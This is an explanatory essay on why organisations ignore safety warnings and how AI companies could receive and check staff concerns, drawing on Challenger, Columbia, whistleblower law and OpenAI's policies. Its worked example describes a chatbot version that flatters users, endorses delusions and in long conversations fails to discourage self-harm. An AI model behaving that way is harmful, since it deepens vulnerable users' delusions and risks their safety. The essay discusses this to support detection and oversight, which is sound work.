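A clear warning can reach the right person and still change nothing. Information systems researchers Mark Keil and Daniel Robey interviewed auditors who had reported serious trouble in software projects and seen nobody act on it. The researchers called this the "deaf effect".

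Later experiments tested the "deaf effect", in which decision-makers disregard bad news about a project. In *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response*, Cuellar (2007) asked 105 undergraduates to play a project leader who had just received a report of serious problems and had to either launch the system or hold it for more tests. Cuellar varied how credible the reporter seemed and whether reporting problems was part of that person's job. Both affected how relevant the students thought the warning was, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to hold the launch. In an earlier experiment, *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006), the reporter's gender also made a difference.

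Cuellar (2009) combined three experiments and a case study in *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*. Decision-makers were more likely to ignore or overrule a warning if they thought the risk of failure was low, if they overestimated their own control over events, or if the workplace seemed highly political. In a similar role-play, experienced managers were more willing to continue a troubled project when the scenario described the auditor who warned them as an opponent rather than a trusted partner.

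Decision-makers can reasonably give more weight to a reporter with a good record, who is more likely to be right, but they go wrong when they judge a warning by the reporter's job title instead of the evidence. Someone in customer support may be the first to see that a chatbot is encouraging delusions, but a product manager may think that only the safety team should judge the model's behaviour. If a safety researcher reproduces the problem and presents the result, the manager gets the same facts from someone whose job is to report them. The qualified person in an EU drug company has a similar advantage, because their job is to raise safety problems.

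The experiments may also partly explain why, in 2026, OpenAI executives answered a warning about monitoring by pointing to the release schedule. It is unclear from the public account whether they doubted the employees, thought the danger was small or cared more about the date. The remedy would be different in each case, since better evidence could persuade executives who underestimate a danger but not those who understand it and go ahead anyway.

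### Organisations get used to a fault

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to close a joint in one of its booster rockets in cold weather, and hot gas had escaped. Engineers had known for years that the seals could be damaged. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how they came to accept this damage.

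The original design allowed for no damage to the O-rings. When engineers found some after the second shuttle flight in 1981, they investigated, decided that a backup seal gave enough protection, and judged the risk acceptable. They found more damage after later flights and gradually widened the range they considered normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", in which people come to treat departures from their own standard as routine. On her account, managers followed NASA's procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives, and each decision looked reasonable in light of the previous one.

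The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. NASA managers challenged their evidence. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew the recommendation. The officials who gave the final approval never heard about the dispute.

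The engineers were right, but they had made a poor case. They had looked for a pattern only among the flights with damaged seals, which included a warm launch as well as cold ones. The information needed to support their warning already existed, but nobody put it together until the presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. The pattern was then much clearer, with seal damage on three of the 20 flights at joint temperatures of 66°F (19°C) or above and on all four at 63°F (17°C) or below.

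NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. The accident board later found foam loss on 65 of the 79 flights for which it had photographs. Foam was not supposed to come off, but shuttles kept returning safely, so NASA had come to see the damage mainly as a repair job between flights.

Engineers tried at least three times to get images of Columbia's wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue the requests. Some managers believed that nothing could be done about serious damage, though the board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but possible. The board also observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the usual requirement was to prove it was safe. They could hardly do that without the images. According to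 Shortform's *How Fear Leads to Silence in the Workplace*, a summary of Edmondson's account, one of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, was reprimanded for his first attempt and then felt unable to speak up. Columbia broke apart on its way back to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. NASA later created a formal procedure for dissent.

People easily read too much into a run of safe flights. If foam loss had a one-in-twenty chance of destroying the shuttle on each flight, there would still be about a 5% chance of 60 safe flights in a row (0.95^60 ≈ 0.046). Sixty safe returns therefore make a risk that high unlikely, but they can't show that the risk is low enough for a crewed spacecraft.

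In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) tested how people respond to near misses, in which only chance prevents failure. They first asked students and NASA staff to rate a project manager whose decisions led to success, failure or a near miss. Participants rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one. In further experiments, people who knew of earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who didn't. Those who knew felt safer, even though they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure.

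How people see a near miss can affect whether it makes them more or less cautious. *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015) discusses later work by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, who found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more precautions when they saw it as one that almost happened. Leaders may influence which view prevails. A study of problems on uncrewed NASA missions between 1989 and 2010, reported by Design World, found that the agency recognised more near misses when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project.

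An AI company could drift as NASA did. Suppose each update to a chatbot flatters users slightly more than the last, and testers compare each candidate only with the version it would replace. Every step may look acceptable, even if the fifth version would have shocked the people who approved the first. Testers could catch the drift by also comparing each candidate with a fixed standard, such as the company's written rules or a version from a year earlier.

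### When more reports are a good sign

In the 1990s Edmondson studied drug errors in eight nursing units at two hospitals. Units with better teamwork and leadership had higher recorded error rates, though she had expected them to make fewer errors. An observer who did not know the results then visited the units and found large differences in how openly staff discussed mistakes. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably more willing to report errors, rather than making more of them. She writes in HR Magazine that nurses in less effective teams stayed silent about the errors they saw.

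Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors each had actually made. Edmondson notes that hundreds of studies have since examined psychological safety, her term for a climate in which people can speak up without fear of punishment or embarrassment. They have found that groups with more psychological safety tend to report more errors and perform better. These findings are mostly correlations, so good performance may also make people feel safer.

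The number of reports depends on both how many problems a team has and what share of them people report. Suppose one chatbot team has 20 problems and reports 80% of them, while another has 40 and reports 10%. The first team files 16 reports and the second files four. An executive who looked only at these totals would praise the second team and investigate the first, and employees would learn that reporting problems gets a team into trouble.

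To interpret a rise in staff reports, a company needs a second measure that doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to speak up. It could have reviewers read a random sample of conversations from each product, count the problems, and check how many of them staff had already reported. If reports rise while the number of problems in the sample stays level, staff are probably speaking up more. If both rise, the product is probably getting worse.

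### Hindsight, selection and false alarms

Once people know how events turned out, the warning signs look obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known nineteenth-century war and telling some of them how it had ended. Those who were told an outcome judged that it had been more likely all along, even when it was false. Readers of an accident report also know the outcome. Vaughan tried to avoid the problem by reconstructing what the engineers knew at each stage, which is one reason she judges them less harshly than many other writers do. But she still knew which fault had destroyed the shuttle, and therefore which documents were worth reading.

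Researchers also tend to study organisations because something terrible happened there. Avoision's *How to Avoid Catastrophe* (2019) quotes an article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, who found that several near misses had come before every disaster and business crisis they studied. This doesn't establish how well near misses predict disasters, because many organisations may have had just as many without coming to harm. A fair test would include those organisations too. The same problem affects lessons from the Columbia space shuttle disaster and from General Motors' faulty ignition switch, which contributed to fatal crashes.

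Many warnings turn out not to reveal a real problem, as do most of the potential signals that EMA reviews. A manager who rejected every warning might be right most of the time and still make a terrible mistake in the one case that mattered, while a manager who stopped every launch after a warning would delay many harmless or useful updates. To judge either manager's decision fairly, we would need to consider what the manager knew, what a quick check would have revealed, and what would have been lost by waiting.

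These objections weaken the case studies more than the experiments, in which researchers assign people to different situations and compare what they do. The experiments provide evidence of the reluctance to pass on bad news, the deaf effect and the tendency to take more risk after a near miss, but many of the participants were students responding to imaginary situations, with little to lose. The results show that these tendencies exist, but not how strong they are in a company with a launch date and billions of dollars at stake.

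The evidence on organisational silence comes mostly from interviews and surveys, although the experiment on powerlessness supports one part of the theory. The evidence for normalization of deviance comes mainly from case studies. The near-miss experiments make it more plausible by showing that individuals feel safer after a lucky escape, but they can't reproduce a whole organisation lowering its standard over years.

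Tracking warnings from the time they are raised would give better evidence than looking back for them after a disaster. An AI company could record every concern when it arrives and have someone check a random sample of the rejected ones six months later. It would then learn how often its managers dismissed a warning that turned out to be right, and whether they were more likely to listen to certain teams or kinds of evidence.

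## Receiving a concern from an employee

A company can track warnings only if employees know where to send them. Intake covers the steps from an employee noticing a problem to someone starting to check it: who may report, where the report goes, who must answer and how soon. AI companies have published little about this process, and most of the detail comes from OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), a 13-page document that took effect in January.

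### Who may report, and to whom

OpenAI's policy applies to employees, interns, agents and an "extended workforce" of people who work for other firms. Including contractors makes sense because they often read conversations or answer support mail and may see a problem first. But in the policy's passage on misconduct, OpenAI asks the extended workforce to go to their own employer first if the matter doesn't involve an OpenAI employee and isn't an emergency. A contractor who reads a worrying conversation between ChatGPT and a member of the public might think this applies and send the concern to a firm that knows little about the model.

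Each possible recipient has a weakness:

- A manager knows the context and can act the same day, but may have a stake in the launch.
- The safety team can test the claim. It may also be short of time, and an employee in another department may not know anyone there.
- An anonymous line suits people who are afraid. The staff who run it usually can't judge a model's behaviour themselves.
- The board can overrule executives, so it is the natural place for a complaint about them. Directors couldn't sort through dozens of routine concerns.

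OpenAI recommends that employees first raise AI safety concerns in ordinary discussion, during research, product development or launch meetings, because these questions need a lot of context. Anyone who is uncomfortable doing so, or whose concern remains unresolved, can go to the Compliance team or use the Integrity Line, a 24-hour reporting service OpenAI introduced in April 2024.

A single channel is easy for staff to remember and keeps reports from getting lost between departments. Having several lets employees avoid a recipient who may be the problem. A company can have both advantages if it accepts concerns anywhere and puts them all in one log. The employee in the invented example has already written to a manager about the chatbot that seems to reinforce delusions. The manager would then have to enter the message in the log that day, in the employee's own words, even if the manager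 thought it was mistaken.

### Named or anonymous

Anonymity helps people who fear punishment, but it makes a concern harder to check. An investigator may need to ask which version of the model the employee used or what else was in the conversation. Decision-makers also give more weight to reporters they find credible, as the experiments on the deaf effect showed, and they can't judge an anonymous reporter's record.

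A two-way anonymous line solves the first problem. OpenAI says its Integrity Line lets Compliance ask an anonymous reporter questions, and that the company cannot access the metadata that could identify them. The content of a report may still reveal who wrote it. If only four people had tested the new chatbot with prompts about number plates, the product team could easily guess who had complained.

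Many employees would probably be satisfied with confidentiality, meaning that only the person handling the concern knows their name. OpenAI promises to share names only with those who need to know them. Only the European Union appendix to its policy requires the company to get a reporter's consent before revealing their identity, with an exception where the law requires disclosure.

### What the form asks

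A good form collects what the first checker will need without making the employee prove the case. The invented employee might fill one in like this:

| Question | Invented employee's answer |
|---|---|
| What did the model do? | It praised a user's belief that number plates carried messages for him and offered to decode them |
| Which version was it? | The one now in the A/B test |
| How can someone else repeat it? | Full conversation attached, with the same prompts run on the current version |
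| Who could get hurt? | People who are losing touch with reality |
| Has it happened to real users? | Three support emails describe similar conversations; no known injury |
| Is there a deadline? | The company plans to release the version to everyone in ten days |
| What are you unsure about? | Whether the three users already held these beliefs |
| Who may see your name? | Only the person handling this |

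A company may have several versions in use at once, so without an answer to the version question, the checker could test the wrong one. With the deadline, the recipient knows how quickly to act. The support emails contain private health information, so the form should link to them in a restricted system rather than have them pasted into a document that many people can open.

Only the first question should be compulsory. A long list of required fields would reinforce the belief that staff need solid data before they speak up. OpenAI tells staff to report possible misconduct even if they aren't sure it qualifies, but warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. It is better to respond to a vague report by asking the employee a question, which is another reason to have a channel that works in both directions.

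### Owners, deadlines and unanswered concerns

Someone has to be responsible for each concern from the day it arrives. At OpenAI, Compliance tracks concerns, consults experts and tells the people who raised them how the review ended. Compliance has the advantage of not building or selling the product, but it depends on experts who may have worked on the model, and it has no special knowledge of how chatbots affect vulnerable people. The invented company could make a safety researcher from outside the product team responsible for each concern and have Compliance check that the researcher meets the deadlines.

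The owner should hold a role that will still exist after a reorganisation. In August 2026 Calcalist, citing the Financial Times, reported that OpenAI was breaking up its Preparedness team, which worked on extreme risks, and distributing its duties among other groups. OpenAI described the change as integrating safety more closely with research and model development. A form that sent concerns to a team by name would need updating as soon as such a change took effect.

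Under its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, counts these timelines among the policy's main improvements. But they apply only to reports of misconduct. Someone who raises an AI safety concern will be told when the review is over, and the policy sets no deadline for that.

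The invented company, with its launch ten days away, could name an owner for the concern by the next working day and send a first answer within three working days. The answer should include what the owner checked, what they found and what happens next. A reply of only "Thank you, we take this seriously" would not encourage employees who stay silent because they expect speaking up to change nothing.

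If the owner doesn't answer, the employee needs to be able to take the concern to someone else. Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance may pass a concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The employee can't require this, and AIWI points out that the policy describes no way for people who disagree with the outcome to appeal or go directly to the board committee.

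The scope of the review makes this more important. According to OpenAI, the goal is to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance could therefore close the hypothetical case once it learned that the product team had discussed the delusions and decided to launch. This limit is reasonable because compliance officers are badly placed to overrule researchers on a technical question. But it offers little to an employee who thinks the right people had all the facts and still made the wrong decision.

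A company could make the first escalation automatic. If the owner missed the three-day deadline, the log would send the concern to the head of safety, and two days later to the executive who approves the launch. The employee wouldn't have to go over anyone's head, which many people believe they should never do. But automatic escalation can't help when a warning has already reached the executives, as the 2026 emails about test monitoring at OpenAI had.

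### What the companies have published

OpenAI's policy is unusual in covering everyday harm. Its examples of AI safety concerns include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, "unsafe, biased, or misleading outputs that could cause harm" and weaknesses in launch processes. The hypothetical employee's concern clearly falls within these examples. OpenAI's earlier *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) was less clear about where to take such a concern. The three-page document directed staff to managers, HR, the legal team or the Integrity Line, and AIWI found it confusing about what would trigger an independent investigation.

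Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has published a policy for reporting failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for managing catastrophic risks. A concern about a chatbot encouraging one person's delusions would normally fall outside that framework. Staff may well have other ways to raise such a concern, but this policy doesn't guarantee them any.

| Company | Published material on internal reporting | Does it cover everyday behavioural harm? |
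|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy, with AI safety concerns as a separate category | Yes |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No, unless the behaviour also breaches that framework |
| Google DeepMind | No whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, according to AIWI; Google has a general code of conduct | Not specifically |
| Meta | No whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, according to AIWI; a general code of conduct | Not specifically |
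| Microsoft | A general code of conduct with an anonymous reporting option | Not specifically |
| xAI | No whistleblowing policy as of January 2026, according to AIWI | Unknown |

General codes of conduct mainly cover breaches of the law or of company rules, such as fraud and harassment. An employee could probably use the hotline for reporting these breaches to report a dangerous chatbot, but the person answering might not know what to do with the report.

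AIWI thinks companies with unpublished policies are unlikely to have better systems than OpenAI's. That may be right, but a company can run a good process without describing it publicly, and a detailed policy doesn't show that anyone follows it. Publishing a policy does let employees see what the company has promised them before they decide whether to raise a concern.

### What the law guarantees

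In the United States, where most employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, employees may be unable to enforce the promises in a company's internal policies. AIWI warns that standard employment contracts usually preserve management's discretion. The law sets minimum protections, but these vary by place and by the kind of danger.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It protects employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, whether they report to the authorities or to a superior. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it to report a concern. They must share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, except those accused of wrongdoing. In January 2026 AIWI found no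 commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though OpenAI may provide them in practice. The policy also lets everyone use the anonymous line, which the law does not require.

SB 53 would probably not protect the invented employee. Unless the company has broken the act itself, the law only covers dangers that come from a catastrophic risk. Its thresholds for a single incident are the same 50 deaths and $1 billion as in OpenAI's governance framework, except that it also counts serious injuries. The invented chatbot would not meet them. The employee also may not count as someone responsible for dealing with critical safety incidents, as the act requires. California's older whistleblower law covers more staff, but only if they reasonably believe they are reporting a legal violation.

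Employees in the European Union have broader rights. Since August 2026, the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employers with at least 50 workers must run an internal reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. Staff can also report directly to the authorities. The directive also protects people such as contractors, job applicants and former employees. It covers disclosure to the press only in limited circumstances, such as when the public is in imminent danger or an earlier report was not acted on.

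The directive might protect the invented employee if they worked in the EU and had reasonable grounds to suspect a breach. The AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause significant harm, and requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. It is debatable whether a chatbot accidentally trained to flatter users breaks either rule. The employee doesn't have to be right about that, and OpenAI says in its EU appendix that it protects good-faith reports even when the law's application is uncertain. Still, an employee without legal training would have to think about legal violations when their real worry is that a user might get hurt.

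The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, would remove much of that difficulty. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the bill would protect people who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Federal law already uses this test for government employees, and the courts haven't required a catastrophe to meet it. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* adds that the bill covers independent contractors and reports made inside the company as well as to the government.

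The invented employee would have a good chance of protection under this test. Delusions that lead people to stop their medication are a danger to health, and a conversation that others can reproduce makes the danger specific. A court might still ask whether one experiment and three emails show that it is substantial. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) warn in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that the bill could leave out contractors who test companies' models and employees who report violations of state AI laws.

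The bill had stalled in committee and was not yet law in autumn 2026. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the defence bill passed by the House with a Senate committee's version, so the full Senate had apparently not finished its own. If the protections don't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, their supporters will have to reintroduce them in the next one.

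For now, federal protection depends on what an employee reports and sometimes on who receives the report. AIWI cites a Supreme Court ruling that the anti-retaliation rules of the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, don't protect people who report only inside their company. An employee who follows company policy and tells a manager first can therefore have less protection than one who goes straight to the financial regulator. New York is an exception among the states because its law covers substantial and specific dangers to the public as well as violations.

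### Whether reporting channels help

The best large-scale evidence comes from ordinary companies. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by the accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, analysed more than a million internal reports from US public companies, supplied by a firm that runs reporting hotlines. Companies whose employees used the system more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines later. A rise of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% lower settlement costs over three years. For example, if a company with average use faced 100 lawsuits and paid $10 million in settlements, a similar company with fairly heavy use would face about 93 and pay about $8 million.

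This counts against the fear that a hotline merely creates a paper trail for lawyers to use, but it doesn't prove that the reports prevented lawsuits. Managers who listen may both attract more reports and keep their companies out of trouble. Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, theft or accounting, where an investigator can compare someone's conduct with a rule. It is harder to settle whether a chatbot is too agreeable, and no comparable study exists for AI companies.

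Boeing's experience shows that a company can have reporting channels its staff don't trust. After two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft killed 346 people, Congress ordered a review of the company's safety culture. The expert panel read more than 4,000 pages of documents, held over 250 interviews and published its report in February 2024. It found a disconnect between senior management and other staff on safety. Employees questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems, which included a programme called Speak Up, would keep communication open and protect them from retaliation. Some were also unsure which system to use.

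The panel was also concerned that managers who influenced employees' pay and careers could be involved in handling those employees' reports. To fix this, the company has to take the investigation away from the reporter's own management, and then tell staff what earlier reports achieved. Another hotline would not solve the problem. A single log would help with the confusion over systems.

AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies. AIWI is a campaigning organisation with an interest in that conclusion, but a company could easily check by asking a random sample of its staff where they would report a dangerous model and whether they would expect an answer. If most people named a channel that no longer existed, the company would learn more from that than from the number of reports it had received.

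### Retaliation and the duty of confidentiality

OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation, which includes dismissing, demoting or isolating someone. It also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. Staff may take a concern to a regulator, the police or Congress without telling the company, but they don't have the same freedom to go to a journalist or an outside researcher. A company has good reasons for such limits, since a description of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker and support emails contain other people's private information. But the rules can also keep embarrassing facts from the public.

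This conflict became public in 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter. According to AI News, they wanted a way to raise concerns anonymously with boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for people who shared confidential information about risks after other routes had failed. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the signatories made few specific allegations, possibly because their agreements prevented it. In July, whistleblowers asked the US financial regulator to examine whether OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were legal, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to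 investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. OpenAI published its first policy on raising concerns in October 2024.

Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), summarising the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president who had opposed its plan to allow erotic conversations. The company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation Beiermeister called "absolutely false", and said her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised.

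On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The three, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed the letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a body called the Mission Advisory Council. The first two are also the highest bodies to which Compliance can send an employee's safety concern.

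Balesni and Korbak had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported Korbak's account that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason for his firing was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Balesni said the company had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it.

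OpenAI denied punishing the three fired employees for speaking up. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), the company said that all three had broken its rules more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," and strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations on outside evaluators and on keeping models open to monitoring. OpenAI has not published details of the alleged violations.

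Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the dismissals were justified. If staff could never be dismissed after raising a concern, anyone who feared losing their job could protect themselves by raising one. But a company that wanted to remove a critic could usually find a breach of some confidentiality rule, particularly if the critic's work involved talking to outsiders. Colleagues see only that people who worked on safety have gone, so the dismissals may discourage others from raising concerns even if OpenAI had good grounds for them.

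AIWI cites research in which people who reported internally made up more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws, and suggests that internal reporting may increase the risk of retaliation. The figure alone can't show that, because if 95% of whistleblowers report internally first, they would make up most of the cases even if outside reporting were more dangerous. It does show that employees who keep a concern inside the company can still face retaliation.

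Companies could reduce the conflict by writing down in advance what staff may tell each outside evaluator, so that someone in Korbak's position would know the limits and could point to them later. When a company wants to dismiss someone who has recently raised a safety concern, it could first have a person outside that employee's management review the evidence, and it could give the employee its reasons in writing. The company could still dismiss the employee if the dismissal was justified.

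The invented employee can also take precautions, such as submitting the conversations and support emails through the company's own form. Forwarding users' messages to a friend at another organisation could get the employee disciplined. AIWI recommends seeing an independent lawyer before escalating anything serious. It also runs a service that lets insiders ask outside experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, the employee could ask whether encouraging a delusion is likely to make it worse, without naming the company, the chatbot or any user.

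## Checking whether the concern is real

Whoever takes responsibility for the hypothetical employee's concern has to find out whether the new chatbot version (version B) encourages delusions more than the current one (version A). They don't have to prove that version B has harmed anyone, just as validating a drug safety signal doesn't require proof that the drug caused harm. With ten days until the launch, they wouldn't have time to prove it anyway.

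### Turning "it feels off" into a test

Experienced testers often sense a problem before they can define it. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's model-behaviour team thought a candidate for the April 2025 update to GPT-4o felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Staff can measure both, for example by counting the replies that end with an offer to continue and those that praise the user for an ordinary remark.

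The hypothetical owner might write down the claim that version B agrees or adds details more often than version A does when a user says that ordinary objects carry messages for him. The owner should also decide in advance what result would count against the claim, because people are tempted to keep adjusting a test until it gives the answer they expect. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) similarly advises drug-safety teams to set rules in advance, as far as possible, for choosing which reports to investigate, and to document every decision.

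Next, the owner repeats the employee's conversation several times on both versions, with the same settings users have, because chatbots can answer the same prompt differently each time. If version B praises the number-plate theory in eight runs out of ten and version A in only one out of ten, the employee probably didn't just get an unlucky reply.

The owner can then build a small evaluation in a day or two. It might contain 50 conversations in which users describe various delusions, and 50 that look similar but involve no delusion, such as a novelist developing a paranoid character or a woman whose former partner really is following her. Without the second set, a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. The people scoring the replies shouldn't know which version of the model produced them.

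### Replaying real conversations

A company can also build a test from real conversations. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used the chat histories of 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. The researchers removed identifying details and selected 589 stretches of conversation, most of them about 20 messages long. After each user message, the model under test saw the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. Another model then scored the reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. The new replies were not added to the conversation, so every model saw the same messages. But this also means the test can't show how a user would have reacted to a more sceptical chatbot.

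A fair comparison of two versions needs fresh replies from both to the same prompts. Delusion-related behaviour appeared in 86.2% of the original replies that the researchers scored, but in only 50.3% when they gave the same conversations to GPT-4o, which had written most of the originals. They had deliberately chosen conversations in which a chatbot behaved badly, and a fresh attempt is likely to be less extreme. A later model, GPT-5.4, scored 15.6%, about 71 percentage points below the original replies but only about 35 below GPT-4o's fresh ones. Measuring GPT-5.4 against the original replies would therefore overstate the improvement. The invented owner would make the same mistake by comparing fresh replies from version A with the alarming ones in the support emails about version B.

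Behaviour also got worse in longer conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the share of replies that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% after the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A short test like the invented employee's could miss this kind of problem, so the evaluation should include some very long conversations. OpenAI said in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that it was developing evaluations that simulate extended conversations about mental health.

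Automated scoring is fast but unreliable. The scoring model that Moore and colleagues used matched human labels 77.9% of the time. Suppose version B endorses delusions in 36% of replies and version A in 12%, and a scoring model mislabels 22% of the replies that endorse delusions and 22% of those that don't. The measured rates would be 42% and 29%, a gap little more than half the true size. People therefore need to read a sample of the replies.

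### Asking a clinician

An engineer can count how often a chatbot agrees with a delusion, but may not know which replies would make the delusion worse. For example, a gentle question about why the number plates feel important could be good care or feed the belief. The owner in the invented example could show a psychiatrist 20 pairs of replies, without saying which model version produced each reply, and ask which reply in each pair is riskier and what a good reply would have been.

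Asking two or three clinicians is better than asking one. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reported that experts judging whether replies were desirable agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. OpenAI could call on a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists. A company without such contacts should arrange them in advance, because finding a psychiatrist and agreeing on confidentiality terms could take most of the ten days.

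### Counting complaints

Meanwhile, the owner can search all the support emails and written feedback about both versions. The employee found three emails, but suppose that a wider search finds these invented numbers:

| | Delusion-related complaints | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version B | a = 60 | b = 1,940 | 2,000 |
| Version A | c = 45 | d = 4,455 | 4,500 |

Drug-safety analysts would test these figures for disproportionality, which here means checking whether delusions make up a larger share of the complaints about version B than of those about version A. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

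PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (60 / 2,000) ÷ (45 / 4,500) = 3% ÷ 1% = 3.0

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares delusion-related complaints with all the others:

ROR = (a / b) ÷ (c / d) = (60 / 1,940) ÷ (45 / 4,455) ≈ 3.06

The results are close because delusions account for only a small part of each total. To see how much the odds ratio might vary by chance, analysts calculate a 95% confidence interval:

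exp[ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)] ≈ 2.07 to 4.52

They may also calculate chi-squared, which measures how far the counts are from those expected if delusions made up the same share of complaints about both versions. Here it is about 35, or 34 with Yates's correction, a standard adjustment. Chance alone would produce a value that high far less than once in a million times.

*Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* lists the usual cut-offs. A proportional ratio deserves attention if it is at least 2, chi-squared is at least 4 and there are at least three reports. An odds ratio deserves attention if the lower end of its interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports (some analysts require five). Version B easily passes both tests. Analysts use the lower end because a ratio based on few reports has a wide interval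 and is less likely to pass.

### What a ratio of three leaves open

A ratio of 3 doesn't mean delusions are three times as common among version B's users. If 100,000 people had used version B and 75,000 had used version A while these complaints came in, each version would have had six delusion-related complaints per 10,000 users. The ratio would be 3 only because version A's users complained more about everything else, perhaps because of a login fault that was fixed in version B. Databases of side effects don't record how many people take each medicine, which is one reason specialists advise against using these ratios to compare two drugs. An AI company knows how many people used each version, so it should also calculate complaints per user.

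The ratio can't establish the cause either. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from the World Health Organization's database, which had 167 reports of stroke in people taking insulin when 114 were expected. But people take insulin for diabetes, which raises the risk of stroke. When the researchers looked only at reports from people with diabetes, there were fewer reports of stroke with insulin than expected. An A/B test gives some protection against this error because the company assigns versions at random. That protection would disappear if users could choose the new version.

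Publicity alone can produce a high ratio. In 1999 the same database received 42 reports of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine, against 0.4 expected, because a fraudulent study had made people suspect a link. The owner in the example should check when the complaints arrived. If 40 of the 60 people who complained about version B did so only because a post about it had gone viral, the ratio without them would be about 1.0.

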